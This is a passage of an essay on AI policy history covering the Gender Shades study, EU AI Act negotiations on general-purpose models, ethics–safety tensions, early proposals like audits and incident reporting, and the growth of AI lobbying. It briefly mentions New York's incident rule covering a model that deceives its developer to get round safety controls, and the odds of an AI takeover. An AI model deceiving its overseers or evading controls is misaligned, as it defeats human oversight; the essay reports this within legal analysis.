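In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that guess whether a person in a photograph is a man or a woman. Developers often judged face software by its overall accuracy, which can hide large differences between groups. For example, one face recognition system had scored 97.35 per cent on a standard collection of celebrity photographs, but about 78 per cent of the people in them were men and about 84 per cent were white.

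The two researchers built a more balanced collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because those parliaments had many women and, between them, a wide range of skin colours. A dermatologist sorted the faces on a six-point scale of skin types. The programs made mistakes on up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women but on no more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. They might have done worse on security footage, because official portraits are well lit and show people facing the camera.

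Guessing somebody's sex is a different task from identifying them, so the study doesn't show how often police software picks out the wrong person. But Buolamwini and Gebru pointed out that police face recognition networks already included at least 117 million Americans, and warned that a confident but wrong match could lead to a false accusation. This later happened to Robert Williams, whose story Schiff and Schiff sent to state legislators.

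The study gave campaigners evidence of a measured fault in products already on sale, from a test the companies could repeat. It also gave them an obvious policy to ask for, which was that somebody should check such software on all kinds of people before the police or an employer relies on it.

AI ethics advocates were well organised in Europe too. In November 2021, 114 civil society organisations signed *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights*, a joint statement on the proposed law. Computer Weekly reported that European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, coordinated it. The signatories wrote that AI worsens existing power imbalances and often does the most harm to the most marginalised people. The AI safety field, by contrast, had only a handful of advocacy bodies. Most of the 114 presumably also worked on many other issues, but they knew how to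 lobby and were already lobbying.

### A law about uses

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, the draft sorted AI systems by risk. It banned some uses, set strict rules for high-risk systems, required some transparency about others, and left the rest almost unregulated. Software that screens job applicants could face strict rules, while a spam filter would not. This approach fit many of the ethics advocates' concerns, since Buolamwini and Gebru had worried about hiring, among other decisions.

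The EU's draft rules did not suit general-purpose AI, the EU's legal term for models that can serve many uses. A large language model becomes a hiring tool or a spam filter only when someone builds one with it. Under the draft, the firm that built the hiring tool would have had to meet the requirements, even if it had bought the model from a much larger company and knew little about how it worked. According to the Mozilla Foundation, the draft effectively exempted the model's original developers from several requirements.

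AI safety groups noticed the gap early. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) came out on 4 August, during the public consultation. Six days later, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge published its researchers' response (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021), *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*). In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) recalls that the Future of Life Institute and others warned in that consultation that the draft did not address general-purpose AI. Risto Uuk runs the institute's European policy work, so he is crediting his own side with foresight, but the consultation took place more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

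The institute presented itself as concerned with more than extinction, and it made demands that many of the 114 organisations could have signed. Its top recommendations included a ban on AI manipulation that harms people's fundamental rights or seriously distorts their decisions, according to its summer newsletter (Future of Life Institute (2021)). It also wanted the law to cover addictive advertising technology, which it linked to misinformation and extremism.

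Slovenia, which held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, proposed a separate article on general-purpose AI in November 2021. The Council represents the member states' governments, so the idea now had official standing. The Effective Altruism Forum discussion *How do they define general purpose AI systems?* included both excitement that an important government might regulate general AI for the first time and doubt that the new article would have any more to do with aligning AGI than the rest of the Act. The doubt was better founded, because putting a general-purpose system on the market did not by itself bring it under the Act. The duties fell on whoever gave the system a use that the Act regulated.

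### Ten groups and one letter

Six months later, the institute sent negotiators the exact wording it wanted. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) proposed a legal definition and three further articles. Developers would have to:

- make their systems accurate, robust and secure, and meet the Act's other high-risk requirements as far as possible;
- assess how people might foreseeably misuse the systems, and keep checking for new risks;
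- give safety information to the companies that used them;
- register the systems in an EU database;
- pass an assessment involving an approved outside body before putting them on sale.

The institute's case for these rules was practical, and its document never mentions extinction. Hundreds of products might rely on one model, so a single flaw could spread to all of them. The institute's main example was research showing that a general-purpose model was biased against Muslims, a bias that could end up in news articles, teaching materials and chatbots. It also noted that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, had unexpectedly learned to write simple computer programs, and that such models had revealed personal data. It also argued that nearly all the developers were large American or Chinese companies, and that without new rules, small European firms would have to make those companies'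 models comply. Much of this business argument came from ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI.

AI ethics advocates and safety advocates were soon working together. In June 2022, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and his co-author Uuk warned in *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (Shrishak and Uuk, 2022) that leaving out general-purpose systems had put both fundamental rights and safety at risk, and that Slovenia's article still failed to address their harms. On 25 October, ten organisations sent a joint letter calling for developers to have duties before their models reached the market (Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI*, 2022). The signatories included EDRi, Access Now and the Irish council, alongside two AI safety groups, the Future of Life Institute and The Future Society (Future of Life Institute, 2022).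 They argued that only a handful of companies made these models and that all of them could afford to comply.

Industry had also organised by then. In September 2022, ten European software associations asked the EU to leave general-purpose AI out of the Act, according to Open Future's *BSA publishes open letter on GPAI* (2022). They called its inclusion a "fundamental departure" from the law's purpose and warned that it would severely harm open-source development. BSA, the software trade group that published the letter, said its members supported the Act's objectives but wanted only the minimum necessary rules.

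This letter counts against the critics' premise that no industry lobby had organised against rules on advanced AI before 2023, since one had done so in Brussels two months before ChatGPT's release. It also fits Green-Lowe's view that a serious proposal creates opposition whenever it appears. Despite this opposition, member states agreed a position in December 2022 that gave the developers of general-purpose systems some obligations. The French government had been pushing the idea for much of that year, so ChatGPT did not prompt it.

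### From an extra article to a 3 per cent fine

ChatGPT made the regulation of general-purpose AI more urgent. In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed dedicated rules for foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products. AI ethics organisations had asked for something similar that April, when the AI Now Institute released a policy brief that its staff wrote with Timnit Gebru and others. The brief argued that general-purpose AI carried serious risks and that the EU's AI Act must not exempt it. More than 50 people and institutions signed it.

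Companies spent the autumn trying to weaken the rules. About 15 trade associations wrote to the negotiators before a round of talks in early October, warning against rules that would "stifle innovation" (Agence Europe). That month, Google (2023) proposed that the law set only general objectives and leave it to voluntary codes to specify how to assess risks and which models to cover. It also wanted any extra tier of rules to depend on how models performed in tests rather than on how much computing power or data their developers had used. In November, DIGITALEUROPE (2023), a trade association, joined a statement recommending that the rules for foundation models focus on sharing information and helping companies comply.

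Some governments and companies wanted to exempt foundation models from the binding rules and rely on codes of conduct instead. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* replied that companies could pick the parts of a code they liked, and nobody could force them to follow the rest. It said this would leave the people who knew least about the models to deal with the dangers.

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 that kept binding rules and added a voluntary code. A developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give other companies the information they need to use it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data. Developers of free and open-source models have only the copyright and training-data duties, unless their models pose a "systemic risk", meaning a society-wide danger such as help with large cyberattacks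 or biological weapons. Developers of systemic-risk models, open or not, must also evaluate the models, test how they respond to attacks, protect them from hackers and report serious incidents.

The Council formally adopted the Act on 21 May 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Historic Timeline*. The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, order a model off the market and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Uuk reported in July that more than 20 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, had signed the code of practice that explains how to comply. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

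The Future of Life Institute got much of what it had asked for in 2022. The Act places duties on the original developers and requires evaluations of the most capable models, similar to the misuse assessments the institute wanted. The institute did not get the compulsory outside check before sale, and developers can use the voluntary code to show that they comply. The Future Society also supported the final Act.

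How much either group changed the result is uncertain. The institute says that Uuk contributed to shaping the rules on general-purpose AI and systemic risk, and in 2022 it noted that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had suggested a version of its definition. But ALLAI, Mozilla and AI Now also wanted the rules to cover developers, and after ChatGPT a law on AI that ignored chatbots would have looked absurd. The negotiators might have written similar rules without help from people worried about extinction. Even so, because of the early work, they were already negotiating an article on general-purpose AI when ChatGPT came out, so the Parliament could expand an existing idea. Kingdon's model of policy windows predicts this kind of advantage.

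The history also bears on lock-in, one of the main fears behind restraint. The first draft was badly suited to general-purpose models, but negotiators corrected it within three years, while the law was still being negotiated. Reopening a finished statute would have been much harder. The final version leaves many details to the code and to the Commission's new AI Office, which employed more than 125 people by July 2026. Officials can therefore update their expectations without a new law, which reduces the risk of lock-in but also gives companies many chances to argue for weaker standards.

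### Why the two groups dislike each other

AI ethics and AI safety advocates got on less well than the October 2022 letter might suggest. A month later the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just started working on safety at OpenAI, told an audience in Texas that the two communities "despise each other". In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Aaronson overstated the hostility, but that his remark holds more truth than one might wish. Häggström has tried to work in both fields but says his heart is mostly on the safety side.

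Häggström traces the conflict between the AI ethics and AI safety camps mainly to competition for attention and resources. Many ethics advocates say that talk of extinction draws attention away from other issues, and these complaints multiplied after the open letters of spring 2023. Häggström had expected safety researchers to make the same complaint about the ethics camp. He found a few dismissive remarks, including some by Yudkowsky, but the demands that the other side keep quiet came overwhelmingly from ethics advocates.

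Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) collected ethics advocates' objections to the AI safety community in *Views on AI aren't binary*, while warning that the two camps are partly stereotypes. Ethics advocates say that safety researchers assign probabilities to disasters without evidence and believe AI companies' hype about their products. They also think the safety community, largely highly educated white men from comfortable backgrounds, is too uniform to speak for humanity. In their view, such people worry about extinction because it is the one harm from AI that could reach them. They even object to the word "safety", since a person arrested because of a faulty algorithm isn't safe either.

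Ethics researchers also complain about how they have been treated. They had warned about algorithms for years while struggling for funding, and some suffered professionally for it. Then companies that had ignored them took up the risk of human extinction. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go further and trace the safety community's ideas to a group of futurist movements with roots in eugenics. According to Häggström, Torres expects even the safety advocates who now call for a slowdown to rejoin the AI race once they think they have solved alignment.

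Safety researchers reply that their critics rely on insults like "ghost story" and seldom explain why a machine more capable than people would be controllable. Häggström suspects that ethics speakers, wanting to seem sensible, dismissed science fiction so often that they came to believe the idea of extinction was silly. He also thinks that people who see most problems as conflicts between privileged and marginalised groups find it hard to make sense of a danger that would kill everyone. He calls these explanations speculative, and both rest on the assumption that the other side has no good argument. An ethics advocate may instead think uncontrollable AI is very unlikely, and Bristow and colleagues identify disagreement over that likelihood as one of the root differences between the two sides.

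Häggström places part of the blame on safety advocates, including himself, who often justified their work by the vast number of people who might live in the distant future. He now thinks this made the danger sound less urgent than saying that everyone alive might die within years. He also confirms Grace's account of a near-taboo on slowing AI down, and notes that the heads of the leading companies praise safety while racing ahead.

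The restraint probably made the suspicion worse. Someone who saw safety researchers work for AI companies and never ask governments to limit those companies could easily conclude that the researchers were on the companies' side. Safety researchers who publicly supported binding rules gave other campaigners a reason to think otherwise. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties could write an article with Uuk because both wanted the same paragraph in the law.

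### Five headlines about the end of the world

Experiments can partly test the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024 for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Each sample was balanced for gender and political ideology.

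Participants saw either five headlines with short introductions or nothing. One group read that AI might threaten humanity's survival, another read about present dangers such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

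The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity for catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not reliably reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who had read them also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing such harms. Participants in every group, including those who had just read the extinction headlines, thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

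In the second experiment, however, the headlines about extinction lowered people's rating of how much present harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the researchers corrected for multiple tests, and there was no such effect in the larger third experiment. The paper's title is therefore a little stronger than its evidence. Emma Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

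The experiment also measured only what individuals thought just after reading a few headlines. Ethics advocates worry at least as much about which subjects governments take up, who gets grants and whom officials invite to meetings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make well-documented harms less visible. A summit on extinction takes up some of a minister's limited time, whatever the public thinks.

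Nobody has measured that kind of crowding out well. Häggström points out that attention to one subject can either reduce attention to others or increase the total, and cites a comparison in which AI ethics gained substantially in attention and funding after the spring of 2023. But so much else changed that year that the letters may have had little to do with those gains. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) adds that ChatGPT could explain both the investment in AI and the fear of it. It accepts, however, that executives could distract from present harms by talking about extinction while resisting regulation and offering to regulate themselves.

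### Whether there was room for more advocates

The negotiations in Brussels suggest that safety groups could have done useful policy work before 2023. A defender of restraint might say they would have been wasting their time, because ethics advocates were already involved and had better evidence and far more organisations. But the Future of Life Institute, a newcomer with strange worries, got ten organisations to sign a letter, and a member of the European Parliament suggested a definition much like its own. Its contribution was useful because few of the groups campaigning on surveillance or discrimination had reason to think about models that did not yet have a particular use.

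Officials listened to the institute partly because it talked about bias, privacy and small businesses. The record doesn't show how the same officials would have responded to an argument about extinction in 2022. Safety advocates who care most about extinction may feel that the institute succeeded by leaving that argument out, and Segerie complains that groups still do this now. But some of the duties the institute asked for, such as assessing misuse and watching for new risks, would help against both discrimination and a dangerous loss of control, so it did not have to give up its aims to find allies.

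The coalition was therefore real, but limited to particular measures. Its members could agree that developers should test their models and be accountable for them without agreeing on what those models might eventually do. This agreement survived the quarrel over the pause letter. Ethics researchers attacked the Future of Life Institute for the letter in March 2023, but within weeks Gebru and her colleagues were urging the EU to regulate general-purpose AI, as the institute had done since 2021. They published their own brief, however, and cooperation may have been easier in Europe than it would have been in the United States, because the Commission had already proposed a law that everyone could try to amend.

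A safety group in 2019 could probably have found partners for rules on testing, documentation or accident reporting, but it would have found far fewer for a limit on how powerful AI may become. Many ethics advocates thought AI that powerful was a fantasy that helped companies sell their products, and they would have seen little sense in a law against it.

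## Whether there was anything worth asking for before 2023

Allies would have been little help to safety groups that did not know which rules to ask for. Defenders of restraint can point to the doubts Muehlhauser expressed in 2021. But people in and around the community published proposals before 2023, and governments have since passed laws on many of the same subjects.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It was the first state law specifically on the safety of the most advanced AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York completed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, and Illinois enacted SB 315 that July. All three laws follow the same basic template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025,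 covers many of the same topics.

### Ten recommendations from 2020

In April 2020, 59 researchers proposed ways for outsiders to check what AI companies say about their own work. They noted in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) that more than 80 organisations had published AI principles, but that outsiders could rarely tell whether the organisations followed them. They wrote that passengers' trust in an aeroplane comes from the laws and institutions that keep it safe and owes little to its maker's publicity. The group included Toner, Dafoe, Bengio and staff from OpenAI and Google.

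Their first recommendation was independent audits. A company may have good reasons to keep trade secrets and personal data from the public, but an auditor could examine them in confidence and report whether the company's claims were true. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) made the same case a year later. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) went further and proposed that governments license private regulators, which would compete for developers' business and keep their licences only if they achieved results the government had set.

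From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to have an independent auditor check their compliance every year (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor compares a company's conduct with the company's own published safety plan (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026), so a company with a weak plan could still pass. Brundage and colleagues had also suggested measuring companies against independent standards. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement too, but it was dropped during negotiations over the final law. Companies that sign the EU code agree to let qualified outsiders test their models (AI Frontiers, *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*). Two of the 59 researchers, Bengio and Markus Anderljung, helped lead the work on that code (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose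 AI Models*, 2025).

Another recommendation was that companies share more information about AI incidents. Few companies volunteer it, because a company that admits a failure takes all the embarrassment while its competitors also learn from the mistake. Brundage and colleagues suggested that a neutral body collect reports in confidence, remove the names and pass on the lessons. They thought the experience could eventually help governments write reporting rules.

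New York will do something very similar. Under the final text from the New York State Senate (2026), a developer must report a critical safety incident to a new state office within 72 hours. The office will keep the reports confidential and, from 2028, publish an anonymised summary each year. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger, according to the think tank Brookings.

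The 2020 proposal was broader, however, and counted any unexpected or unwanted behaviour that causes or could cause harm. New York's definition mostly requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, such as more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round safety controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The state might therefore never receive a report of a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody.

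Some smaller suggestions from 2020 have also become law. The researchers wanted employees to have safe ways to raise concerns, and California now protects whistleblowers. They wanted public funding for academics' computing costs, and SB 53 provides for a public computing cluster.

All this counts against the claim that nobody had useful ideas, but few of the ideas were policy proposals when they first appeared. Of the ten recommendations, only the one on computing costs was plainly directed at a government. The others were directed at companies, researchers or standards bodies, and most called for voluntary action. On audits, the group asked only for a task force to "research options", because nobody had yet established how to audit an AI system. A campaigner who took the paper to a legislator in 2020 would have had to turn its suggestions into a bill.

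### An office to watch AI

The clearest early demand on governments came in August 2021, when *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* proposed that governments set up teams to track what AI systems could do and how people were using them. Jess Whittlestone, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and Jack Clark, of Anthropic, wrote the paper. They pointed out that governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, yet mostly learned about AI by occasionally consulting experts.

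They distinguished between measuring, which reduces uncertainty about something at one moment, and monitoring, which repeats the measurement so that officials notice changes. A team might test products already on sale for bias, follow progress on standard research tests, or track who controlled the largest supplies of computing power. Tracking computing power was especially useful as an early warning, because research published in 2020 had found that language models improved predictably as developers used more of it. Officials who knew where computing power was going could guess who would soon have the most capable systems.

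Whittlestone and Clark's proposal deals with uncertainty better than most, because it gives officials a way to learn. A government doesn't need to know whether AI will be dangerous to start paying closer attention. Citing Collingridge, they argued that better information would let governments intervene earlier and less heavily. Muehlhauser, who had published his doubts a month earlier, was among the people they thanked for comments and discussion.

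They also predicted that if governments ignored them, companies would release products that took officials by surprise, and that the surprise would lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". The prediction about surprise describes the arrival of ChatGPT fairly well, but the one about lawmaking fits less well, at least in Brussels, where negotiators already had an article on general-purpose AI to build on.

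Britain announced its AI Safety Institute a little over two years after the paper. Whittlestone and Clark had also thanked Matt Clifford, whom the British government later chose to help organise the Bletchley summit, so he had evidently come across the idea by 2021. ChatGPT probably did much more than the paper to persuade ministers to pay for the institute.

Monitoring is still far from complete. *The Closing Window* (August 2026), a paper, again asks governments to make developers report their models' capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks. It also says that existing tests often miss important capabilities. A government that had waited for reliable tests before setting up a monitoring office would therefore still have no office.

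### Chips, staged release and liability

Early proposals on computing hardware were mostly about keeping track of it. Brundage and colleagues wanted at least one laboratory to measure exactly how much computing power a single project used, and Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to know who could make the equipment and who owned it. Computing power now helps determine which models the state laws cover. In New York, for instance, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

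The United States had also begun to control AI through hardware before ChatGPT, restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It wanted to preserve a strategic advantage over a rival, and American developers could still buy as many chips as they liked. The restrictions show that a government can act on AI hardware, but they are weak evidence that the United States would have limited its own companies for the sake of safety.

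OpenAI also tried staged release. In February 2019 it published only the smallest of four versions of its language model GPT-2. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the decision, explains that larger versions tended to write more coherently and that people might misuse them. OpenAI released the rest over nine months, while it and its partners studied possible harms. Staged release depends on keeping the unreleased models secure. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, but somebody leaked the model itself 12 days later (*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023)). New York's law requires developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they release a model, but lets them decide the pace of release.

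Proposals for liability, meaning a duty to pay for the harm one's product causes, have had the least success. The European Parliament asked for liability rules on robots in February 2017. The European Commission proposed a directive on liability for AI in September 2022, then dropped it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Illinois's law gives injured people no new right to sue, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026). They can still try ordinary lawsuits, but the new state laws do little to help them.

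| Proposal | On paper by | What governments have done since |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | April 2020 | Illinois will require them from 2028; New York dropped them; the EU code calls for outside testing |
| Incident sharing | April 2020 | California, New York, Illinois and the EU require reports |
| Government monitoring | August 2021 | Britain has a testing institute; New York is creating an office |
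| Hardware controls | April 2020 (measurement only) | The US restricts chip exports; state laws use a computing threshold |
| Staged release | February 2019 | The three state laws leave it to companies |
| Developer liability | February 2017 | The EU abandoned its directive; Illinois gives no new right to sue |

Each idea was clearly in print by the date given, but several are older. For example, the Partnership on AI had already begun a database of incidents when Brundage and colleagues recommended sharing incidents.

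The table also leaves out some central duties in the new laws that neither the 2020 recommendations nor the 2021 proposal contained. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* lists California's. A large developer must publish a plan identifying which capabilities would make a model catastrophically dangerous and what the company would do about them. It must also report to the state every three months on catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. Whittlestone and Clark had expressly said they did not want governments to have privileged access to companies' internal information.

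### Plans for robots and pictures

Their reluctance to seek companies' private information is one sign of how quickly a sensible plan could become outdated. In 2021 researchers published much of their best work openly, so a government team could learn a lot by reading papers and buying commercial products. It would have learned much less about powerful models that companies had built but not released, which the quarterly reports are meant to cover.

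The paper's suggested pilot projects also reflect when it was written. One was a competition to find flaws in computer vision systems, another would have measured progress in industrial robots, and a third would have used research publications to compare countries' strengths. Whittlestone and Clark did discuss language models, but a government that followed only their list of pilots could have spent 2022 studying computer vision and robotics without examining language models.

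The European Parliament's 2017 resolution had aged even less well. In it, Parliament asked for a register of advanced robots and suggested that the most sophisticated might one day need legal status as "electronic persons". Campaigners who spent 2017 arguing over whether a robot could be a legal person would have done little to prepare anyone for chatbots. The EU's first draft of the AI Act had a similar fault because it focused on intended uses.

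A law that copied OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 might have been obsolete within a few years. OpenAI released the model in stages by size and let anyone download it. Developers later offered their most capable models mainly as online services, which they can monitor and withdraw. A legal waiting period between sizes of downloadable model would not have applied to most of those models.

Numerical thresholds go out of date fastest. New York's RAISE Act originally covered developers based on how much they spent on computing. Before the law took effect, legislators agreed to replace that test with one based on annual revenue of $500 million, according to the National Law Review. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations may not last long either. Only a handful of models exceed it now, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes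 Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

### Dean Ball and the wrong frame

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, makes a broader argument against acting early. He takes superintelligence fairly seriously, but thinks that people who are eager to act will lock a bad framework into law. He considers the American government too incompetent and self-serving to use strong powers over AI well. He therefore prefers light regulation and wants much more certainty than most safety advocates do before the government intervenes.

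Recent events give some support to the fear of lock-in. New York and Illinois adopted most of California's definitions, so any mistake in them now applies in three states. Once companies have hired staff and written procedures to comply with a definition, they have a reason to defend it even if it no longer makes sense. An early law based on robots, or on the intended use of each product, might have spread in the same way.

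Other events suggest that lawmakers can correct poorly framed rules. New York replaced its spending test within months, and the EU had earlier corrected its draft, though both made the changes before the rules took effect. Illinois kept the common template but added audits, so copying a law doesn't always prevent improvement.

Ball and his opponents also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 50% will accept a clumsy law if it lowers the risk at all, while someone who thinks the chance is tiny will worry more about the law than the takeover. Very few legislators in 2018 would have accepted the 50% figure. Early advocates therefore needed a proposal that seemed worthwhile to people who doubted the danger and would do little damage if its drafters had misunderstood the technology.

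### Demands that would have lasted

A government office that monitored AI could have adapted as the technology changed. Suppose Congress had created one in 2019 with twenty staff and instructions to report each year on what the most capable AI systems could do. It would probably have begun with image recognition and games. When language models improved, the staff could have changed their tests without asking Congress for a new law. Whittlestone and Clark similarly recommended starting with small pilots so that a government could learn from each one before building more.

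The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement, has adapted in this way before. In 2019 it tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. Those tests did not cover chatbots, but the Biden administration set up its own AI safety institute inside NIST in 2023, where there were already staff who knew how to evaluate AI.

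An office of this kind could still have failed. Whittlestone and Clark warned that a measurement team might have no connection to the officials who make decisions, in which case its reports would change nothing. A new government could also close the office or give it other work. These are reasons to expect limited benefits, which is a different concern from the fear that an early mistake would do lasting harm.

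A simple disclosure rule would have been a little harder to write, because it would have had to specify who must disclose. A rule covering whoever used the most computing power would have applied to GPT-3 in 2020, while a rule for particular products, such as face recognition, would have missed it. The research on language models published that year gave advocates a good reason to base the rule on computing power. They could have avoided setting a fixed threshold by covering, say, the ten largest training projects each year. Such a rule might have required companies to describe their tests and report serious failures, as the new state laws do.

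Proposals about how companies behave have aged best. A company has a motive to hide failures whether it makes robots or chatbots, so incident reports, outside checks and whistleblower protection remain useful when the technology changes. Proposals that named a product, a release method or a number have aged much worse. Liability is a partial exception. A duty to pay for harm could apply to almost any technology, but governments would not adopt it, and an early campaign might have met the same resistance.

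However, a vague proposal is more likely to look right in hindsight. Nobody can show that a task force to research audits was a mistake, whereas a detailed audit law from 2020 might have required tests that companies could pass without being safe. The list of successes also makes the early papers look better than they were, because many other ideas from those years have disappeared.

The claim that nobody knew what to ask for is therefore true mainly of strong measures. In 2021 nobody had a good basis for deciding which models a government should ban or what test a model should have to pass before release. But experts had already described outside audits, incident reports and a monitoring office, and at least the last two were ready to draft. These measures would have given officials more warning and better evidence, though they would not have stopped a company from building a dangerous model.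 New York's office, for example, will receive reports on such risks, but the developer will still decide whether to release a model.

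## Whether the 2023 surge provoked organised opposition

Even a workable AI safety proposal now faces many opponents. The number of federal lobbyists working on AI has more than doubled since 2022, and political funds spent tens of millions of dollars on AI in the 2026 elections. Defenders of restraint can call this counter-mobilisation, a response to the safety community's advocacy. Critics can answer that companies would have organised anyway once AI was worth so much money.

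### What each explanation predicts

| | If advocates provoked it | If money made it inevitable |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Opponents organise soon after safety campaigns and bills | Lobbying grows with the industry, whatever advocates do |
| Targets | Safety bills and the politicians behind them | Any decision that affects profits, including subsidies and contracts |
| Stated reasons | Advocates exaggerate the danger, and their rules do harm | Costs, competition with China, the need for one national law |

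Timing is the hardest of these to use as evidence. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four months before the pause letter, so opposition that grew during 2023 could be a response to either. Both explanations could be partly right if the AI boom supplied the opponents' money and safety bills gave them a reason to spend it.

### Lobbyists by the thousand

Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stricter AI rules, has counted AI lobbying in Washington in two ways. *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* (Cheng and Tanglis, 2024) counted the organisations whose disclosure forms mentioned AI or related subjects such as driverless cars. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) counted individual lobbyists and added data centres to the search. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, searches the forms only for "AI" and "artificial intelligence", according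 to *AI Lobby Expands*. Its totals appear in ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025) and Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*.

| Year | Organisations (OpenSecrets) | Organisations (Public Citizen) | Individual lobbyists (Public Citizen) |
|---|---|---|---|
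| 2019 | – | 270 | – |
| 2020 | about 150 | 297 | 1,311 |
| 2021 | – | 262 | 1,269 |
| 2022 | about 160 | 272 | 1,332 |
| 2023 | 460 | 566 | 2,210 |
| 2024 | 648 | – | 3,101 |
| 2025 | 774 | – | 3,570 |

The OpenSecrets figures for 2020 and 2022 are approximate because they come from percentage changes. The columns can't be combined because their methods differ too much, but each is flat until 2022 and jumps in 2023. By 2025, about a quarter of federal lobbyists worked on AI at least some of the time.

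The flat years partly support the critics' claim that AI companies had not yet organised. But more than 1,200 people were already lobbying on AI in each of those years. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, lobbying firms have earned almost $420 million from AI-related work since 2019, nearly $300 million of it since the start of 2023. That leaves roughly $120 million for 2019 through 2022. Much of that work probably concerned driverless cars, robots and military contracts, but an AI safety bill in 2020 would still have faced experienced lobbyists.

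All these counts cover every AI issue, not only safety. A hospital association's lobbyist who mentions AI once in a year counts as much as one who fights a safety bill all year. Firms don't have to disclose how much they spent on each subject. Some of the lobbyists wanted stricter rules. In 2023, for instance, 63 advocacy groups employed 425 of the 3,410 lobbyists whom Cheng and Tanglis counted, a total that counts a person once for each client.

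The companies that build the most advanced models started with almost no lobbying. OpenAI began lobbying in 2023, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025), and Anthropic first registered to lobby that year. Their lobbying spending has since grown quickly, and so has Nvidia's, which makes most of the chips used to train AI.

| Federal lobbying | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–September 2026 |
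|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $260,000 or $380,000 | $1.76m | nearly $3m | $3.75m |
| Anthropic | $210,000 or $280,000 | $720,000 | $3.1m | $5.64m |
| Nvidia | – | $640,000 | $4.9m or $6m | $6.04m |

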